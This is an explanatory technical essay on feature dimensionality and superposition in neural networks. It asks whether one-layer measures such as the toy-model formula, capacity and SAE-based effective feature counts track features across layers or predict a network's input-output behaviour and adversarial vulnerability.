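# Do feature dimensionality measures taken at one layer track representations across layers?

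## Features, layers and the claim to be tested

Feature dimensionality is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of a dimension one feature has to itself inside one layer of a neural network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defined it for a very small network with a single hidden layer and synthetic features. Researchers have since applied it and related measures to networks with many layers, where nobody has a full list of the features and each layer's output is the next layer's input. How much a value from one layer reveals about the other layers, or about the network's final output, is much less clear than what the value means in the small network.

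### Layers and features

A neural network passes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through a chain of layers to produce an output, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers from the previous layer by a matrix of weights, which gives a list of weighted sums, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. A layer with 512 neurons has a 512-dimensional activation space, and each input corresponds to one point in that space.

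Some neurons respond to one recognisable property of the input. Elhage and colleagues, for example, point to neurons in the image network InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and neurons that respond to only one seem to be rare in large language models. So researchers mostly look for directions in activation space rather than for single neurons.

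On this view, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a wheel" or "is in French". Its feature vector is the direction and length with which the network writes it into a layer. An activation vector h is then roughly a sum, h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where aᵢ is the strength of feature i on this input and vᵢ is its vector. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. The best-known example is from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Only the step from features to activations is linear. Whether a photograph contains a wheel is a nonlinear function of its pixels, and the earlier layers have to compute it.

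The definition of a feature is not fully settled, although the formula assumes a fixed list of them. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the third and admitted that it is slightly circular. In their review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) allow for units of information that a network reuses across contexts but that have no natural description in human terms. The choice of definition affects measurement because one feature's share of a dimension depends on which other features are on the list.

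### Superposition, and why sparsity makes it affordable

A space of m dimensions has room for at most m vectors at right angles to one another. Networks routinely store more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give two cases that are easy to count. The image classifier ResNet-18 reads scores for 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions, and the language model Llama 3 8B reads scores for more than 128,000 vocabulary items from 4,096. In superposition, some feature vectors must point partly towards or away from others, so when one feature is active, a readout along one of those other vectors picks up an unwanted part of it, called interference.

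*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, gives an example of three features represented in two dimensions. Each feature is an arrow of length 1 from the same point, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. A feature's readout is the inner product of its arrow with the activation vector. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −½ and −½. The two negative values are interference, and a ReLU removes them, so the reading is exact. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the readouts are ½, ½ and −1, and both features are recovered at half strength. If all three are active at strength 1, the arrows cancel and the activation vector is zero. It is also zero when no feature is active, so no readout method can distinguish the two cases.

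The damage comes from features that occur together, so it stays small if they seldom do. Features are sparse when each is absent from most inputs, as most properties of text or images are. For example, few sentences mention any given person. Shi and colleagues quantify the benefit in an even smaller case, where two on-or-off features share a single line, one pointing left and the other right. A ReLU reader makes a mistake only when both are on. If each is on with probability p, independently of the other, the expected squared error for the pair is 2p². A layer that kept one feature perfectly and dropped the other would have an error of p. For features that are on one time in a hundred, sharing the line gives an error of 0.0002, fifty times smaller than the 0.01 from dropping one. The advantage disappears once p reaches one half. It also depends on the reader being nonlinear, since the best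 purely linear one explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

This trade-off is more favorable in larger layers, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto et al., 2026) gives a stricter modern definition of superposition, which the survey by Shi and colleagues adopts. The feature vectors must overlap, and a single decoder must still be able to recover each feature's value to within a stated tolerance, so crowding alone is not quite enough. Superposition also differs from polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several features. For example, if two perpendicular features each lie on their own neuron and both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron then responds to both features, but the vectors are still perpendicular and the features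 don't interfere with each other.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues first measured feature dimensionality in a network trained to compress a list of features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct the list. The input x is a list of n numbers, each defined to be a feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W maps x to a hidden layer h = Wx with m dimensions, where m is smaller than n. The transpose of W maps h back to n numbers, and the output is ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of adjustable offsets. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared error between the output and x, with each feature's error weighted by an importance that the experimenters set. Column i of W is the feature vector of feature i. A negative offset lets the network discard small positive interference, which the ReLU alone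 would let through.

When a network with two hidden dimensions is trained on five features of unequal importance, the number it stores depends on sparsity. When features are usually present, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and does not store the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it stores four, in two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90 per cent it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the same network stores only the two most important features at every level of sparsity.

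This set-up makes measurement about as easy as it can be in a network. The experimenters know every feature because they generated them. The same vectors write a feature into the layer and read it out, and the desired output is the input itself, so the network doesn't have to compute anything new from the features. Together, the two steps give ReLU(WᵀWx + b). WᵀW is the interference matrix, which contains the inner products between all pairs of feature vectors in the hidden layer. Apart from the offsets and ReLU, it also gives how much each input feature moves each output, so a description of how the features are stored also describes how the network behaves. Elhage and colleagues did not assume that this would carry over to other networks. They wrote of their findings as a whole that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and they thought superposition itself, and perhaps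 its connection with adversarial examples, more likely to generalise than the geometry.

### Getting at real networks

The features of a real network are not known in advance, so researchers usually estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network, trained on the activations of one layer to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has dimensions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) uses a version whose training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the active dictionary entries. Many entries match recognisable properties of the input, though Barez and colleagues caution that many may have no causal role in the network. Training an SAE of this kind does not match the entries in one layer's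 dictionary to those in the next layer's.

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes the network mislabel it, though a person would still label it correctly. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses in advance which wrong answer the network should give. Attackers usually find the change by following the gradient, the direction in input space along which the network's error rises fastest.

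The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate such altered inputs during training and teach the network to handle them correctly, often alongside clean ones. Gorton and Lewis (2025) gave clean and attacked examples equal weight in the toy-model experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*.

### Three claims of rising strength

Feature dimensionality, or any other measure of superposition taken at one layer of a deep network, can support claims that differ considerably in scope.

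The most modest claim, the storage claim, is that a dimensionality measure describes how the layer it was taken from stores its features. Suppose that in the fourth layer of an image classifier, the vectors for "fur" and "wheel" point in exactly opposite directions and overlap with no others. Each feature then has half a dimension. If the features and their vectors have been identified correctly, this is true of the fourth layer regardless of what later layers do.

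A tracking claim goes further and extends the number to the same features in other layers. If fur has half a dimension in the fourth layer, it should have about half in the fifth, or at least an amount that one could work out from the fourth. This might fail simply because the fifth layer has more room and spreads the two features apart. It might also fail because the fifth layer recombines features, adding fur to ears and snout to form "dog". Fur may then no longer have its own vector, and its dimensionality in the fifth layer is undefined until someone decides which feature there counts as fur.

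The strongest claim is that a feature's dimensionality at one layer predicts the input–output relation, meaning how a change in an input feature changes the network's final output. Even perfect tracking across layers would not be enough to establish this prediction claim. A feature could have a whole dimension to itself in every layer and still have no effect on the output, if the last layer gives it no weight. Two features could also share a dimension in every layer without their interference affecting the output, if a ReLU removes it each time.

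The claims are ordered by how much evidence each needs, but they do not strictly imply one another. For example, a one-layer measure might happen to correlate with behaviour across a set of networks without tracking anything in particular. Shi and colleagues give a similar warning about their own finer, six-level scale, which runs from "some decoder can read this feature" to an account that predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. In their comparison of capacity measures, they list dimensionality as a measure of geometric allocation that does not bound a network's task loss or a feature's causal use. On that reading, the definition is enough to support the storage claim, but the other two claims need their own evidence.

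The distinction matters because much of the interest in these numbers goes beyond storage to hopes about whole networks. Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to list every feature in a model, as a step towards showing that it will never deceive or manipulate people. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), a study of language models that send each input through only a few of their many sub-networks, treats superposition as an obstacle to interpretability and uses "more monosemantic" to mean "with less superposition". *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) compares such models with ordinary ones using probes, small classifiers that detect a concept from the activations, and takes each probe at whichever layer works best. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a toy model much like the 2022 one to explain how the loss of entire language models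 falls with size. However, they associate representation mainly with the embedding matrix and the output head, the two ends of the network, and assign other work to the layers between.

The strongest conclusions have come from work on robustness, but they conflict. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on the outputs of four stages of ResNet-18 and found that these outputs were easier to reconstruct in versions of the network with more adversarial training. They took this as a sign of less superposition and, together with their toy-model results, as strong evidence that superposition is one cause of adversarial examples. They also argue that an attacker can exploit interference again at every layer, so that errors accumulate. That may well be right, but it is a claim about how layers connect, which reconstruction error at one layer does not measure.

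Bereska and colleagues got a different result with a different one-layer measure. They estimated how many interference-free channels each layer uses, then averaged the estimates across the network, giving more weight to layers with more parameters because they assumed these better represent the network's overall behaviour. Adversarial training raised the average in some networks and lowered it in others, depending on task difficulty and network size. In their full-width ResNet-18, it lowered the count in the early layers and raised it steeply in the later ones.

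## What dimensionality measures record at one layer

Elhage and colleagues first measured the average number of hidden dimensions per stored feature across the whole layer. As they made the features of their toy model sparser, this average stayed at 1 and then at ½ over wide ranges of sparsity instead of falling smoothly. The value of ½ came from features stored in opposite pairs, two to a dimension. They then introduced feature dimensionality to measure what fraction of a dimension each feature gets.

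### The formula for one feature

For feature i, the definition is

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here W_i is the feature's vector, column i of the toy model's matrix W, and ‖W_i‖ is its length. Ŵ_i is the unit vector in the same direction. The inner product Ŵ_i · W_j measures how far feature j's vector extends along the direction of feature i, and it is zero if the two are at right angles. The denominator sums the squares of these inner products over all features in the layer, including feature i. Elhage and colleagues read the numerator as how much the network represents the feature, and the denominator as the number of features that share its dimension.

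The j = i term in the denominator is ‖W_i‖², which equals the numerator. The denominator is therefore never smaller than the numerator, so D_i is at most 1. It reaches 1 only if every other feature vector is perpendicular to W_i. A feature that the network does not store has a zero vector, so the formula gives 0/0, and researchers set the feature's dimensionality to 0.

If all the vectors have length 1, each inner product is the cosine of an angle, and D_i is 1 divided by the sum of the squared cosines:

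| Arrangement | Sum of squared cosines | D_i |
|---|---|---|
| One feature perpendicular to all others | 1 | 1 |
| Two opposite features | 1 + 1 | 1/2 |
| Three features, 120 degrees apart | 1 + ¼ + ¼ | 2/3 |
| Five features in a pentagon | 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5 | 2/5 |

If n is at least three, n vectors of equal length spaced evenly around a circle each have a dimensionality of 2/n. Four features at the corners of a tetrahedron, in three dimensions, each have a dimensionality of 3/4. When Elhage and colleagues plotted D_i for every feature at every level of sparsity, the values clustered at fractions like these, each corresponding to a particular arrangement of the vectors.

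A feature's dimensionality also depends on the relative lengths of the feature vectors. If two features lie on the same line and one vector is twice as long as the other, the longer one gets 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 of the dimension and the shorter one gets 0.2.

### The interference matrix and capacity

Multiplying the top and bottom of the formula by ‖W_i‖² turns it into a statement about the interference matrix G = WᵀW:

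D_i = G_ii² / Σ_j G_ij²

So D_i depends only on row i of G. In the triangle, that row contains 1, −½ and −½, which gives D_i = 1/1.5 = 2/3, as before.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) use this second version as their definition of "capacity" in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, which appeared a few weeks after the toy-model study. They define the capacity of feature i as (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)² and acknowledge that the two quantities are the same. They mostly add proofs about how the values behave.

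Elhage and colleagues noticed that the dimensionalities add up to the number of hidden dimensions m when the features are, in some sense, packed efficiently. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the total can never exceed m. They divide each row of G by its length to get one unit vector per feature. D_i is the square of the i-th entry of the i-th unit vector. Because G has rank at most m, all these unit vectors lie in a subspace with at most m dimensions. For any unit vector in that subspace, the squared i-th entry is at most the squared length of the i-th standard basis vector's projection onto the subspace. Those squared lengths add up to the dimension of the subspace, so the D_i add up to at most m.

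They also worked out when the total reaches m exactly. The features must split into groups at right angles to one another, and the vectors within each group must spread evenly over the directions available to that group. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in three dimensions. Features for "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a perpendicular line. The first three have 2/3 of a dimension each and the other two have 1/2 each, so the total is three and the average is 3/5, which is not the value for any of the five features.

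The total can also fall short of m without any crowding. Take two features in two dimensions whose vectors are of equal length and 60 degrees apart. The squared cosine is ¼, so each feature gets 0.8, and the total is 1.6 instead of 2. But a suitable linear readout can recover both features exactly, because the two vectors are linearly independent. Elhage and colleagues count a layer as being in superposition only if WᵀW has no inverse, so this layer isn't in superposition. A dimensionality below 1 therefore doesn't prove superposition, although they elsewhere describe superposition as what happens when features have fractional dimensionality.

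The discrepancy arises because the formula assumes a readout that takes the inner product of each feature vector with the activations, as the toy model does when it applies Wᵀ. Scherlis and colleagues propose an alternative capacity, computed by stretching the layer's space until the feature vectors spread evenly in all directions and then applying the formula. These values always add up to the rank of W, so the two features at 60 degrees get a full dimension each. The authors suspected that the alternative corresponds to the best linear readout but said they had not checked the mathematics. In a network whose next layer doesn't apply Wᵀ, neither version describes what that layer reads.

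If Wᵀ is the readout and the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance, D_i is also the share of the variance in feature i's readout that comes from the feature itself. The readout is the sum of G_ij x_j over all j, so feature i contributes G_ii² to its variance, and all the features together contribute Σ_j G_ij². Scherlis and colleagues express this share as a squared correlation. In the pentagon, 40 per cent of the variance is signal and 60 per cent is interference. The toy model performs much better than one would expect from these figures, because its features are sparse and its ReLU removes much of the interference.

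### What the same value can hide

D_i squares the inner products between feature vectors, which removes their signs, so two features get half a dimension each whether their vectors are opposite or identical. D_i therefore does not show whether the features are usable. A ReLU can separate the opposite pair whenever only one feature is active, but no readout can separate the identical pair, because the layer holds only the sum of their strengths.

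The sum also doesn't distinguish a few large overlaps from many small ones. A feature gets half a dimension if it has one exactly opposite partner, or if 100 other unit vectors each have a cosine of 0.1 with it, since 100 × 0.01 also adds 1 to the denominator. In the first case, one rare partner can disrupt the feature badly, while in the second the feature picks up a little noise from many sources. Ivanov and colleagues designed their spectral measure partly to recover this kind of information. It uses the matrix WWᵀ, which doesn't depend on the order of the features, and records how each feature's squared length divides among the matrix's perpendicular eigenspaces. Features interfere only within an eigenspace they share, so the measure separates the hand game from the coin toss. D_i alone gives 2/3 and 1/2 without showing which features interfere with each other.

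The formula also does not include how often the features occur. Suppose a feature has an opposite partner that is active only a hundredth as often, with similar strength when active. The partner supplies about 1 per cent of the variance in the feature's readout, but D_i is still ½.

Finally, the result depends on the list of features. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained toy models with 10,000 features and two hidden dimensions. With enough data, the network arranged five features in a pentagon and barely represented the rest. The five had dimensionalities clearly below the expected 2/5. The researchers think this is because the other 9,995 vectors were small but not zero, so their contributions added up. This explanation is plausible. With only the pentagon's features on the list, the denominator is 2.5 and D_i is 0.4. If each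 of the other vectors were a hundredth as long as the pentagon's and they pointed evenly in all directions, including them would add about 0.5 to the denominator and lower D_i to 0.33.

### Counting features in a whole layer

The simplest whole-layer measure uses the squared Frobenius norm, ‖W‖²_F, which is the sum of the squared lengths of the feature vectors. In the toy model, a stored feature has a vector of length close to 1 and an ignored feature has one close to 0, so the sum is roughly the number of stored features. Dividing by m gives features per dimension, ‖W‖²_F / m, which is 2.5 for the pentagon. Elhage and colleagues plotted the inverse, m / ‖W‖²_F, as "dimensions per feature". For the pentagon this is 0.4, the same as D_i, because all five features have equal shares.

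The measure does not depend on the angles between feature vectors. Five unit vectors pointing the same way in a two-dimensional layer also give 2.5, although the layer could not recover any of the five features. Each feature would have a dimensionality of 1/5, for a total of 1, the lowest possible for a layer that stores anything.

‖W‖²_F / m also depends on the scale of the weights, as Bereska and colleagues point out. Doubling every weight in W quadruples it and leaves every D_i unchanged. The toy model's task roughly fixes the scale, because the same weights must encode each feature and return it at its original strength. Even there, the vectors drift from length 1 when the network compensates for its offsets. An ordinary ReLU network doesn't have this constraint. Doubling one layer's weights and offsets and halving the next layer's weights leaves the output unchanged but quadruples the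 measure for the first layer.

### Data points in place of features

Nothing in the formula requires the vectors to belong to features. Henighan and colleagues also applied it to training examples. If X_i is an example and h_i = WX_i is the activation vector it produces, the dimensionality of the example is

D_X = ‖h_i‖² / Σ_j (ĥ_i · h_j)²

where ĥ_i is h_i rescaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all T examples in the training set. Elhage and colleagues had trained on unlimited fresh data. Henighan and colleagues instead fixed the number of examples and varied it, in order to study overfitting, in which a network memorises its training data instead of learning patterns that hold for new data.

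In a small training set, the feature vectors were scattered irregularly and had low dimensionality. The activation vectors of the T training examples formed a regular polygon, and each example had a dimensionality of 2/T, so the network was representing individual examples instead of features. In a large training set, five features formed the pentagon, and the dimensionalities of the examples were small. At intermediate sizes, the error on new data rose before it fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who repeated the experiment, found the same three phases, but his networks needed about 20,000 examples to learn general features, compared with 5,000 in the original. When he varied sparsity, the change came once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the training set.

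Plotting feature dimensionality and example dimensionality together shows whether a layer's geometry is organised around features or around examples. In the small training sets, feature dimensionality alone would have shown only that each feature had little space.

Computing D_X requires only the activations, not a list of features, so the measure is easy to apply to any layer of any network. But the proof of the upper bound applies here too. The values for T examples add up to at most m, so their average is at most m/T. For 50,000 images in a 512-dimensional layer, the average cannot exceed about 0.01, whatever the network has learned. The values are therefore informative mainly when compared between sets of the same size.

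### Effective features

Bereska and colleagues wanted a count for networks whose features nobody knows. Their method starts by training an SAE on a layer's activations. They then run a sample of inputs through it and add up how strongly each dictionary entry activates over the whole sample. The share of entry i is

p_i = (total activation of entry i) / (total activation of all entries)

The shares add up to 1, so they have a Shannon entropy, H(p) = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i. The entropy is low when a few entries dominate and high when many have similar shares. The number of effective features is F = exp(H(p)). Dividing F by the number of neurons N gives the measure of superposition, ψ = F/N. Under this measure, ψ above 1 counts as superposition.

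Suppose a layer has two neurons and the SAE has four dictionary entries, with total activations of 40, 40, 10 and 10. The shares are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is about 1.19, and F is about 3.3, so ψ is 1.65. If all four entries had equal shares, F would be 4 and ψ would be 2. If one entry had 97 per cent of the activation and the others 1 per cent each, F would be about 1.2. F lies between 1 and the number of dictionary entries, and entries that never activate add nothing to it.

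Bereska and colleagues add up activation strengths because the SAE's training penalizes total activation, so an entry has a high activation only if it improves the reconstruction. They reject squared activations because a few extreme values would dominate, and they reject counting how often an entry is active because that ignores strength. In convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in an image, they treat each position as a separate sample and count features across the channels.

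The paper interprets F as the minimum number of neurons that could carry the same features without interference, based on Shannon's source coding theorem. The calculation doesn't seem to support a claim that strong. Entropy describes uncertainty about which one of several alternatives occurs, but many dictionary entries can be active in a layer at once. The shares are also the same whether two entries always activate together or never do, although interference does damage only in the first case. The calculation also leaves out the directions of the entries, so if the four entries in the example belonged to a layer with 512 neurons, ψ would be below 0.01 even if two of them had almost the same vector. A layer with a low ψ therefore has enough neurons to keep its features apart, but may not do so.

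Bereska and colleagues more cautiously describe the measure in their limitations section as a proxy for representational complexity rather than a literal count of features. They list several assumptions that real networks violate, including that each dictionary entry matches one genuine feature and that features contribute independently. They also note that measuring one layer at a time may miss features spread across several layers.

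### How well the count holds up

The authors tested the measure where the answer was known by training 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into five neurons. Sparsity ranged from 0.001 to 0.999, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. They first calculated superposition directly from the true weights. Both the entropy measure and features per dimension tracked the pattern in the interference matrix, with a correlation of 0.99.

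They then set the true weights aside, as they would have to in a real network. For each toy model, they collected 10,000 activation vectors and trained an SAE with 40 dictionary entries. The entropy measure, calculated from the SAE's activations, had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values. Features per dimension, calculated from the SAE's weights, failed to recover the reference values. It gave values between 0.1 and 0.7 instead of 1 to 4, and the relationship was not linear. They attribute this to the SAE's sparsity penalty, which changes the sizes of its weights.

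This is good evidence that an SAE can recover the count in a network of this kind. But features were almost always active in some models and almost never active in others, so the models' true levels of superposition were far apart. A correlation of 0.94 over that range is weaker evidence that the measure could separate two networks that are nearly alike. The reference values also came from how the toy models store features, so the test does not show whether F predicts how a network behaves.

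The count could also be an artefact of the dictionary, since a larger dictionary may divide one feature into several narrower ones. Bereska and colleagues tested this on networks with 64 hidden neurons trained on three small tasks. Each task was to compute whether the number of ones among four particular bits was odd or even, which limits how many meaningful features there can be. They varied the dictionary's size from half to 16 times the layer's width. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept rising at every size they tried, and with a penalty of 10 the SAE suppressed the features altogether.

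So F is stable only if the penalty is in a suitable range, and its absolute value still depends on the SAE. The authors recommend comparing only networks measured with the same settings. But they also note that poor reconstruction can lower the count, so even with the same settings, part of the difference in F could come from the SAE if it fits one network worse than another. F also depends on the inputs in the sample, unlike D_i, which depends only on the feature vectors.

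### Rank, participation ratio and intrinsic dimension

The older measures of the dimension of a layer's activations all count directions or coordinates. None can give a value higher than the number of neurons, so they cannot count features in superposition.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it contains. The LessWrong post *alternative models of superposition* points to the toy model with five features and two hidden dimensions, in which WᵀW has rank 2 however many of the five features the network represents. The participation ratio, a continuous version of rank, equals (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i², where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix and give the variance along perpendicular directions. It is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and k if the variance is spread evenly over k directions. A related measure, the effective rank, uses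 entropy in place of squares. Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe the set of activation vectors, and this set may curve or branch.

F is calculated much like the participation ratio. Both are Hill numbers, a family of diversity indices that ecologists use to count species. For shares of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, counting the shares above zero gives 4, the entropy version gives 3.3, and the version with squares, 1/Σp_i², gives 2.9. F can exceed the number of neurons because it uses shares among dictionary entries, of which there can be more than N, instead of shares among the layer's N directions.

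Bereska and colleagues tried using eigenvalues on the SAE's dictionary activations and concluded that the rank could never exceed N. That is true of the layer's own activations and any linear function of them, but an SAE applies a ReLU, which can raise the rank. For example, if five features arranged in a pentagon are active one at a time with varying strengths, the layer's covariance matrix has rank 2, but the covariance matrix of five ReLU readouts has rank 5. The eigenvalue approach may therefore be less limited than they thought.

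The measures can differ widely on the same pentagon. The values below assume unit vectors, five equally common features that vary in strength and are never active together, and an SAE that recovers the five directions exactly.

| Measure | Value for the pentagon | What one must know |
|---|---|---|
| Feature dimensionality | 2/5 for each feature | Every feature vector in the layer |
| Features per dimension | 2.5 | Every feature vector, at a meaningful scale |
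| Data-point dimensionality | At most 2/T on average | Activations for all T examples |
| Effective features | F = 5, ψ = 2.5 | Activations and a well-fitted SAE |
| Rank | 2 | Weights or activations |
| Participation ratio | 2 | Activations |
| Intrinsic dimension | 1 | Activations |

The intrinsic dimension is 1 because every activation vector lies on one of five line segments that meet at zero, and a single number gives the position along a segment.

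Feature dimensionality is the hardest of these measures to compute in a trained network. Scherlis and colleagues expected their definition to hold for any layer of a deeper model, but they also assumed that each input dimension is one feature. In the fourth layer of an image classifier, the columns of the weight matrix correspond to the neurons of the third layer, many of which respond to several features. The formula still gives a number between 0 and 1, but it describes how the fourth layer arranges the third layer's neurons. Using an SAE's dictionary entries as the columns is closer to the original meaning, but it makes the result depend on the dictionary. If a larger SAE splits one well-separated feature with a dimensionality of about 1 into two entries with nearly the same vector, each entry has a dimensionality of about ½, even though the network hasn't changed.

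## When one layer's geometry determines the input–output relation

In the toy model, a feature's dimensionality limits how far a small change in the input can move that feature's output. This limit follows from how the model computes its output from its hidden layer, so it may not hold in a network that uses that layer differently.

### From a feature vector to an output

Let v_i be the vector with which a layer stores feature i. If the layer simply adds up its feature vectors, raising feature i by a small amount t moves the layer's activations by t·v_i. The effect on output k then depends on r_k, the gradient of that output with respect to the layer's activations:

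change in output k ≈ t (r_k · v_i)

This is exact if everything after the layer is linear, and otherwise it holds for small t. D_i depends only on the v's, not on the r's, which contain the combined effect of all the later layers.

Drawing conclusions about the output from D_i therefore requires several assumptions. The list of features and their vectors must be correct, and the layer must add the vectors linearly. The network must have one output per feature, and the rest of the network must read out each feature along its own vector, so that r_k = v_k. Under these assumptions, r_k · v_i is the inner product of two feature vectors, which is an entry in the interference matrix G.

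The toy model meets these premises by construction, except for its offsets and final ReLU. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where WᵀW is G. The offsets and the ReLU only determine which outputs are stuck at zero. Suppose two opposite features share a line, with no offsets. The first has strength 0.8, and the second rises from 0 to 0.1. The hidden value falls from 0.8 to 0.7, and so does the first output, as G predicts. The second output rises by 0.1 before the ReLU, also as G predicts, but only from −0.8 to −0.7, so the ReLU keeps it at zero.

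G also determines the strongest attack on each output. If v_i has length 1, row i of G has length 1/√D_i, so an attacker who can change the input by a vector of length at most ε can move output i by at most ε/√D_i before the ReLU. This limit is ε for a feature with a whole dimension to itself and about 1.58ε for a feature in the pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues built their attacks on the toy model from the rows of WᵀW. They had first tried gradient descent, but on very sparse inputs the ReLUs were at zero 99 per cent of the time, which left almost no gradient to follow. So they scaled each row to a tenth of the average input length and kept whichever one harmed the model most. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed features per dimension. Some such relationship was bound to appear, because the measure and the attacks both come from W. The result shows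 that interference can make a network vulnerable, but it is much weaker evidence that W would predict vulnerability in a network with a separate readout.

### Why the decoder has to be the transpose

Elhage and colleagues gave three reasons for decoding with Wᵀ. Sharing one matrix leaves no doubt about which direction belongs to a feature. They expected W to be almost orthonormal, which would make its transpose close to its inverse. Decoding this way also worked in practice. These reasons are sensible in a model of storage, but the choice also means that the geometry of the stored features determines the model's input–output behaviour.

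With a separate decoder W₂, the output is ReLU(W₂W₁x + b), so the input–output relation depends on W₂W₁. The interference matrix W₁ᵀW₁ contains no information about W₂.

Tying the weights also prevents the geometry from changing while the behaviour stays the same. Elhage and colleagues point out that replacing W with OW, where O is a rotation, rotates the hidden layer but leaves WᵀW unchanged. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so every D_i stays the same too. But if a matrix M shears the layer, the tied decoder becomes WᵀMᵀ and the output depends on WᵀMᵀMW, which generally differs from WᵀW. A separate decoder could cancel the shear by including M⁻¹.

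In a later experiment, the same researchers untied the weights and trained a network to compute the absolute value of each feature. They warned that in this network one "can't just study columns of W₁". One pattern the network learned shows why. A neuron takes in feature a with weight 2 and feature b with weight −½, then contributes to output a with weight ½ and to output b with weight 2. If a is 1 and b is 0, the neuron's value is 2, so output a correctly receives 1 but output b receives 4 instead of 0. If b is −1 and a is 0, the neuron's value is ½, so output b correctly receives 1 and output a receives only ¼. A second neuron strongly suppresses output b when a is active, and the final ReLU removes the negative result.

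If the second neuron takes in only a, then a no longer disturbs output b when a is active alone, because the outgoing weights correct for the interference. This correction may make the network miss b when both are active. The incoming weights alone give b a dimensionality of about 0.06, which would wrongly suggest that a overwhelms b.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also tend to learn separate directions for reading and writing when their training allows it. In a forum comment, k uhlig quotes researchers who found that the encoder weights of their trained SAEs were not the transpose of the decoder weights. Where two features had similar dictionary vectors, the encoder weights were offset in a way that reduced crosstalk. This suggests that a feature's own vector is often not the best direction for reading it, but it doesn't show how the next layer reads the features, because an SAE is not part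 of the network it analyses.

### Same geometry, different outputs

The numerical examples from here on are made up for illustration. The first uses the three unit vectors at 120 degrees, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), each with a dimensionality of 2/3. Suppose the next layer computes a single output, the inner product of the activations with a readout vector.

| Readout vector | Effect of feature 1 | Effect of feature 2 | Effect of feature 3 |
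|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

Feature 1 has the largest effect with the first readout and none with the second, although nothing about the storage has changed.

The geometry does put some limits on the relation. The three vectors add up to zero, so the three effects of any linear readout must also add up to zero, and no linear readout can have the same nonzero effect for all three features. This constraint can't be worked out from the dimensionalities alone, because reversing the third vector leaves them all at 2/3 but makes the first two effects add up to the third.

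A feature can also have a full dimension to itself and still contribute to a vulnerable output. If 16 perpendicular features each have D = 1 and a class score adds them all with weight 1, an attacker with a budget of ε can raise each feature by ε/4 and so raise the score by 4ε. This effect is larger than any feature in the pentagon allows, and it involves no interference, because the score is supposed to depend on all 16 features.

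### Same outputs, different geometry

Now take two features stored at (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a dimensionality of 1, and a next layer that reads each feature along its own axis. The matrix

M = [1, 0.8; 0, 0.6]

Suppose a layer represents two features with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the next layer reads them out with the same two vectors. Each feature has a dimensionality of 1. Multiplying the first layer's activations by M = [1, 0.8; 0, 0.6] (rows separated by a semicolon) leaves the first feature's vector where it is and moves the second to (0.8, 0.6). The cosine between them is now 0.8, so each feature has a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 0.64) = 0.61. If the next layer's weights are multiplied by M⁻¹, its readout vectors become (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67). The first gives 1 for feature 1 and 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 for feature 2, and the second gives 0 and 1. Every output is the same as before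 for every input, even though the measured dimensionality of both features is 39 per cent lower.

The new readout vectors have length 1.67, so they amplify a disturbance to the hidden layer by up to that factor. This helps an attacker who can disturb that layer directly, but not one who can change only the input. The lower dimensionality therefore reflects a real change in sensitivity to errors at that layer, but no change in the input–output relation.

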